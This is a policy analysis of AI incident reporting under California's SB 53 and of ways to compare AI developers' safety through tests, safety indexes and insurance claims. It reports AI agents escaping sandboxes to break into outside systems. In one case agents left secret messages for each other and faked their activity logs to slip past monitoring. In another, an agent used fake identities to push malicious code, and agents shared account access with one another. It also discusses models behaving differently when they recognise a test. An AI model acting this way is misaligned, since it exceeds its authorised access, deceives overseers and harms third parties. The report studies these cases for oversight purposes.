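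Whether the deception ground applies is less clear. METR's review, published later that month, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like subverting the developer's monitoring. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to the deception ground, and only if the evaluation was meant to elicit the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply.

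The better defence of Snow's conclusion is that the agents' deception didn't demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Reasonable people could disagree about that, even though the incident is one of the best documented on record. So lawyers at two AI labs could easily reach opposite conclusions about similar incidents that nobody else knows about.

The EU's rules might have produced a different answer, because the code of practice has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches that includes cyberattacks involving the model and doesn't require an injury. However, one of the models involved was unreleased, and the AI Act mainly concerns models on the market. The reports are confidential, so the public may not find out whether OpenAI filed one.

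### Should the threshold be lower?

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had proposed a tougher bill the year before, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. That is plausible, because the bill covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. It would also have required yearly outside audits. But whether an incident "demonstrably increased" the risk is also a matter of judgment, and OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed it. In July, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong, though unfinished.

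A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A regulator that received a report of every minor breach could miss the serious ones. Limiting reports to grave and obvious harms also leaves companies less room to interpret the rules in different ways.

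A regulator who waits for injuries will learn of new dangers late. According to the act's findings, incident reports should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", which surely include agents that can break into other companies' systems. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. With thresholds that high, the state can't easily tell a lab that has nothing to report from one that is ignoring the law.

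California could set a lower but still precise threshold by requiring a report whenever a developer's model gains unauthorized access to another organisation's computer system. That would cover the break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models, but not failed attempts or misbehaviour deliberately provoked inside a sealed test. The state counts dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and a regulator could handle that many reports.

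OpenAI wants the law to go further as well, although it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, describes a post in which the company asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. This would help developers notice break-ins and access to confidential information, which a lower threshold alone wouldn't do.

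### What is law and what is only proposed

California has moved quickly since the summer, but mostly through investigations and recommendations.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| SB 53's duty to report critical incidents | Law |
| Framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for risk (SB 813) | Signed in September 2026 |
| Register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence (AB 1405) | Signed in September 2026 |
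| Wider incident reporting | Proposed |
| State safety standards, with mandatory independent testing | Proposed |
| Emergency power to shut down dangerous models | Proposed |
| Power to cap AI systems' development of their own successors | Proposed |

The proposals grew out of *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which California Governor Newsom issued on September 18. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) explains that the order asked experts to consider a shutdown mechanism and independent audits. The order itself did not require a shutdown mechanism. The state published the resulting recommendations on November 18 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will have to turn the recommendations into law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety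 Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation.

The announcement calls for expanded incident reporting but doesn't mention usage data or say whether the public would see the reports. Both matter more for comparing developers than the number of incidents the state collects. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, also concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report is mainly about giving policymakers better evidence, not helping outsiders rank developers fairly.

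Meanwhile, the state has used its other powers to get information from OpenAI. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and then subpoenaed the company for details about its models' security. In November Bonta sued, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the break-in, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The case may reveal a great deal about OpenAI but won't reveal much about its competitors, so the public record could become even more uneven.

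### How SB 53 differs from the crash-reporting order

The federal order on automated vehicles shows what a more useful reporting law might look like, and also what would still be missing.

| | Federal crash order | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mostly observable facts, such as an air bag deployment | Injury, catastrophic harm or a judgment about risk |
| What starts the clock | Notice from any source, even if unverified | The developer's discovery of an incident |
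| Important new information | The company must update a five-day report | The developer may amend its report |
| What the public sees | Individual reports that name the company, with some redactions | An anonymised yearly summary |
| Maximum penalty | $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series | $1 million per violation |
| Usage data | No mileage | No measure of use |

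The daily penalty for failing to file a single crash report would add up to more than SB 53's maximum fine after 36 days. The embarrassment of being caught may deter developers enough that the state doesn't need a large fine, but secrecy weakens that deterrent too.

IIHS could filter out trivial crashes because the crash reports describe individual crashes, but nobody could do the same with California's summary. Even if the state published every report in full, the descriptions would be brief, and each developer would have used its own judgment about which incidents qualified.

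Neither system provides a denominator. Waymo chooses to publish its mileage, and an AI lab can publish whichever usage figures make it look best.

### Should labs have to report how much people use their models?

The case for requiring usage data is that labs already have it, outsiders can't collect it, and nobody can calculate an incident rate without it. A standard definition would also prevent one company from reporting weekly users while another reports monthly ones. Since California's law applies only to companies that train very large models, a usage requirement would affect few firms.

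With SB 53's current reporting threshold, though, usage data would hardly help. Suppose two developers are equally safe and equally used, and have two critical incidents between them. There would be a 50% chance that both happened at the same developer. Even if every incident happened at one developer, there would have to be at least six for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For usage data to be useful, the state would need to collect reports of less serious incidents too.

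A law would also have to choose a unit that matches the harm. Public use is the wrong measure for agents that escape during training or testing, because no customer was involved. Anthropic's first search for break-ins found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or one in 47,000. Its wider search found four in about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. Both figures are accurate, but a developer free to choose between them could look more than 2,500 times safer by reporting the second. The law would have to require separate figures for testing, training, other internal use and public use, and define what counts as a run.

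Cost is a fairly weak objection to reporting basic usage, because labs charge many business customers by the token and so already keep detailed counts. Monitoring is much more expensive. OpenAI says its stronger security for training and testing has required substantial engineering work and computing power, and has delayed research. Darren Kimura, a technology executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, warns that competitors may be less able than OpenAI to bear such costs. A legislature could require usage figures from every large developer and phase in monitoring duties more slowly for smaller ones.

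Trade secrets are a more serious concern. A figure for internal agent use could reveal how much of a lab's research is automated, and changes in that figure might reveal when a new model was in training. But the number of public users is less sensitive, and the EU already requires large online services to publish theirs. For the rest, a regulator could collect exact figures in confidence and publish only broad bands. If the top of each band were twice the bottom, the comparison between two developers' rates could be off by a factor of about two in either direction, which would hide small differences but not a tenfold one.

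The hardest problem is defensive reporting, in which a company reports in whatever way best protects it. If failing to report brings a large fine, a lab may report every trivial event and leave the regulator to sort through them. If reports lead to bad headlines, it may define incidents narrowly or avoid looking for them. Publishing a rate also tempts a lab to lower it by adding harmless activity to the denominator.

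Objective triggers and audits would limit the first two problems, and fixed units would limit the third. The regulator could also ask each lab how many of its transcripts it searched for incidents and how it searched them, then publish the answers next to the incident counts. That way, a lab wouldn't look worse for searching thoroughly.

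## What can be compared instead of reported incidents?

Outsiders can compare AI developers without relying on the developers' own incident reports by giving every developer's models the same test, grading each company's safety practices, or counting the insurance claims against it.

### A common test run by an outsider

If one organisation tests every developer's models, it can decide how often each model attempts a task and examine every attempt in the same way. No developer then looks safer because it searched less for problems. System cards lack this advantage because each lab largely designs its own tests.

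The best recent example came about by accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well seven models could hack into simulated networks. Some of the agents went outside the simulation and targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 attempts at the exercise. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

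| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally prone to this and every run were independent, the chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten affected runs would be about 2%.

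But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to sustained activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. OpenAI (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another lab's agent had left exposed, so OpenAI's model might have had a better record if AISI had tested it alone. If, for example, only three of the nine Mythos 5 runs would have gone wrong without help from earlier ones, the comparison would be three runs in 43 against one in 35, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

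The five other models' clean records are also weaker evidence than they seem, because those models averaged only about nine runs each. A model as prone to this behaviour as Mythos 5 would have no incidents in nine runs about one time in eight.

AISI didn't design the exercise to compare how well models stay within bounds. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. If Mythos 5 had more of these runs than GPT-5.6 Sol, it would look worse for that reason alone. But AISI also saw agents go beyond the intended task in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake can't explain every case.

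Another problem with the comparison is that AISI published these counts because something had gone wrong. An uneventful evaluation would probably have attracted little notice. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who include the case in their study of AI agents, call the whole record of such incidents "selected by disclosure" and don't use it to estimate how common the incidents are. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour. If it publishes the results for every model, including those that showed none, outsiders will have a much better basis for comparison.

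Irregular, the security firm whose tests led to break-ins by Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models, could provide another basis for comparison. OpenAI disclosed in August that one of its models had also exploited a real website during an Irregular test. If Irregular published how many times it ran each developer's models and how similar the tasks were, outsiders could calculate an incident rate for all four developers.

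### What a test can't show about ordinary use

AISI's figure of 21% for Mythos 5 comes from a test in which AISI set a difficult hacking task, allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It is not the chance that the model will attack someone while working for an ordinary customer. AISI says the models aren't commercially available in that configuration, and that there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

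Two developers could also rank differently in ordinary use, because the one whose model behaves worse without filters may have better filters. Customers use the model and filters together, so a test of the complete product would be more relevant to them, though it would reveal less about what happens when the filters fail.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose models A and B both misbehave in 10% of the runs they treat as real and in none of those they recognise as tests. If A recognises 80% of tests and B recognises 20%, A will misbehave in 2% of test runs and B in 8%. A will look four times as safe, although the two would misbehave equally often in real use.

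Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse, because an agent that thinks its targets are fictional may attack them more freely. Anthropic's models may have done this. AISI has mixed evidence on whether its agents understood that their actions were real, so it is unclear whether its test overstates or understates how often they would knowingly attack real targets.

Testers can make exercises more realistic, but they can't be sure that a model won't detect the test. Comparing its test results with its behaviour in the developer's usage logs would help, but that again requires the developer's cooperation.

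### Grading practices and openness

Experts can grade what companies do to prevent failures. The best-known attempt is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The institute publishes the index about twice a year, and the Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

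| Domain | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether outsiders test a model before its release |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on four safety benchmarks or sets of benchmarks |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether measurable thresholds trigger specific responses |
| Existential safety | 4 | Whether the company has a strategy for controlling far more capable AI |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Quality of the whistleblowing policy |
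| Information sharing | 10 | Whether the company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models |

The graders are seven independent experts, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Each grades the domains closest to their expertise and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the grades to points, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains, so the four governance indicators together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

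*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only how much companies disclose. It has 100 indicators worth one point each: 34 on the resources used to build a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on how people use it. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled disagreements by discussion.

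The 13 companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100. IBM came first with 95. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored between 26 and 46, and xAI and the image generator Midjourney came last with 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains that the bottom two disclose nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks.

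The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop of about a third doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team deliberately made several indicators stricter. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing power it had used for training, though its overall score was among the highest.

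### Do these scores reward paperwork?

The main objection to both indexes is that a company can raise its score by writing documents, without making its products safer. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their initial scores, the companies clarified or added to their disclosures, and scores rose by 9.71 points on average. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The extra openness is useful in itself, but the researchers were scoring the same models both times.

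The safety index has a similar weakness. Two of its indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A customer can learn little about today's products from either. The graders also found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with the companies' policies, so a good policy doesn't guarantee good practice.

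The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work, so a careful company that publishes little could score badly.

The best argument for comparing practices is that they can be observed before anybody gets hurt. The index's graders criticised the whole industry for neglecting the risks of using new models internally. They noted OpenAI's admission that outsiders had finished testing a model only after "some period of broad internal use". The evidence for the index was collected by June 3, 2026, five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. The graders had identified a period when powerful models were running with little outside scrutiny, though they didn't predict the break-in.

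The averages were less helpful, because OpenAI had the highest score for risk assessment in the same edition. A regulator would learn more from each company's listed weaknesses than from its overall grade.

### Do high scores predict fewer incidents?

Readers can roughly check whether the safety index's scores predict incidents, because its graders received their evidence in early June, before any of the break-ins by AI agents during training and testing became public.

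| Company | Overall score | Grade for current harms | Break-ins by its models disclosed since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | None known |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | None known |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | None known |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | None known |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | None known |

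The four highest-scoring companies all had break-ins, and the other five had none that we know of. If scores and break-ins were unrelated, this split would happen once in 126 times. Taken at face value, the table suggests that companies with higher safety scores are more likely to have break-ins.

Surveillance bias is a more likely explanation. The index gives companies credit for letting outsiders test their models, and such tests uncovered several of the break-ins. Anthropic found others by searching its own records, and none of the bottom five has announced a similar search. The leading companies' models may also be better at hacking. To test whether the scores predict harm, researchers would need a list of incidents that would have become public whichever company was involved.

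The safety index isn't fully independent of reported incidents either. One of its nine indicators for current harms covers publicly reported safety incidents and how the company responded. If the graders weighted all nine equally, that indicator would make up less than 2% of the overall score, but they can give it much more weight. They cited the mass generation of sexualised images with Grok when they gave xAI an F for current harms.

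The incidents listed for each company also differ greatly in kind. Anthropic's include a cyber-espionage campaign that the company detected and disclosed itself. Google's include lawsuits over Character.AI, which Google describes as a separate company. Mistral's entry is about hackers who stole its code.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in production. They are better evidence about how seriously a company takes safety, and about how much of its work outsiders can check.

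### Insurance claims

Insurers record claims to decide whether to pay them, regardless of whether a developer wants to look open. In December 2024, Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, published a study of the liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles. They compared these claims with a human benchmark based on more than 500,000 claims over more than 200 billion miles.

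| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected for human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% lower |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% lower |

Two injury claims is a small count, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95% Poisson interval for two claims has an upper limit of about seven, far below 26.

Unlike Waymo's crash rates, the study counts liability claims. A liability claim requires someone to seek payment for harm they blame on the insured driver or company, so the count leaves out many crashes in which another driver hit a stationary robotaxi. Counting claims also avoids having to decide which minor crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

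Claims have biases too. People may be quicker to claim against a large technology company than against a neighbour, which would make Waymo look worse. A company could look better by paying for minor damage itself before anyone contacts an insurer. Claims can also take years to settle, and both injury claims against Waymo were still open when the study came out. Waymo supplied the mileage data and co-wrote the study, so it wasn't fully independent despite Swiss Re's involvement.

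We can't tell from the study whether Waymo is safer than Zoox or Tesla, because neither Zoox nor Tesla has published comparable figures. Their insurers could help by counting claims the same way, but would still need each company's mileage.

There seems to be no public claims data of this kind for AI labs, and insurers complain that they lack credible loss data for AI. Car insurance is a standard product, and an insurer knows which vehicle each claim concerns. But if an AI agent deletes a client's files, the business that used it might claim under a cyber, professional liability or general policy. Nobody can trace the loss to the developer unless the insurer records which model was involved.

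Lawsuits are the closest substitute, since they name the developer and are usually public. But whether people can sue depends on local law, and one event can lead to a lawsuit against several companies. In 2026, Character.AI and Google settled a case over a 14-year-old's suicide, along with four similar cases. Counting lawsuits would add five to each company's total, without showing how much either contributed to the harm or how many people had used the product safely.

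### The evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues propose a way to check whether any of this evidence supports a comparison. Their "evaluation contract" states the assumptions that connect a set of data to a claim. It requires consistency among the capability being judged, the outcome measured, the exposure, the conditions of use, the data collection method and the comparator. It also covers who controls the data and how independent the evaluator is.

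According to the safety index, Mistral, the leading European AI company, "scored dead last on safety". Many readers will take this to mean that Mistral has the least safe products of the nine companies.

| Part of the contract | What the index provides | Does it fit the claim that Mistral's products are least safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A grade for the company's practices, openness and test results | Only partly |
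| Outcome | Mainly policies and disclosures, with some safety benchmarks | Only partly |
| Exposure | The same benchmarks for each company, but no measure of how much people use its products | For the benchmarks only |
| Conditions of use | Standard tests of each company's main model | Unknown |
| Data collection | Public documents, plus a survey that Mistral didn't answer | No |
| Comparator | Eight other companies, graded on the same indicators and scale | Mostly |

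Mistral got an F in five domains and a D- in information sharing, largely because it has published no safety framework and its leaders play down extreme risks. Those are reasonable criticisms of the company, but they don't measure harm. Its weak benchmark results are more relevant because they describe how its model responds. They would support the narrower claim that Mistral's model did worse than most of its rivals' models on those tests.

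A benchmark gives every model the same questions, so exposure is equal within the test, but the index doesn't measure real incidents per use. Test conditions can also differ from conditions of use. Mistral earns 10–15% of its revenue from defence, and a test of whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests is weak evidence of the safety of military planning software.

Five companies answered the survey, and four of them took the top four places. Their answers may have earned them credit for practices they hadn't made public, which Mistral could not get because it didn't answer. Companies that take safety more seriously may also be more willing to answer, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the survey.

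Using the same indicators and scale for all nine companies is a strength, but Mistral's last place depends on a small difference. It scored 0.33 and DeepSeek scored 0.47. Suppose five experts graded each domain. If one of them had given Mistral a full letter grade more in every domain, its score would have risen by 0.2 and DeepSeek would have been last. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

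**Independence.** The graders have no stake in the companies but lack access to their internal records. Waymo's researchers have that access, but they work for the company they are evaluating. Lin and colleagues regard this tension as common, because the people with the best data usually work for the company under evaluation. They recommend outside audits and controlled access to data instead of excluding the company.

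The index supports the claim that Mistral showed the graders less evidence of good safety practice than most of its rivals did. A business choosing a supplier could reasonably ask Mistral why, but it shouldn't conclude that Mistral's products cause more harm.

The contract also has a weakness, because it doesn't define how much mismatch is acceptable. Almost every real comparison fails to match on something, so a strict reader could use the contract to dismiss them all. Lin and colleagues describe it as conceptual and leave the detailed procedures to future work. A sensitivity analysis for each mismatch would be a practical addition, since some mismatches change the size of a result but not its direction, as the choice of boundary for San Francisco did in Waymo's case.
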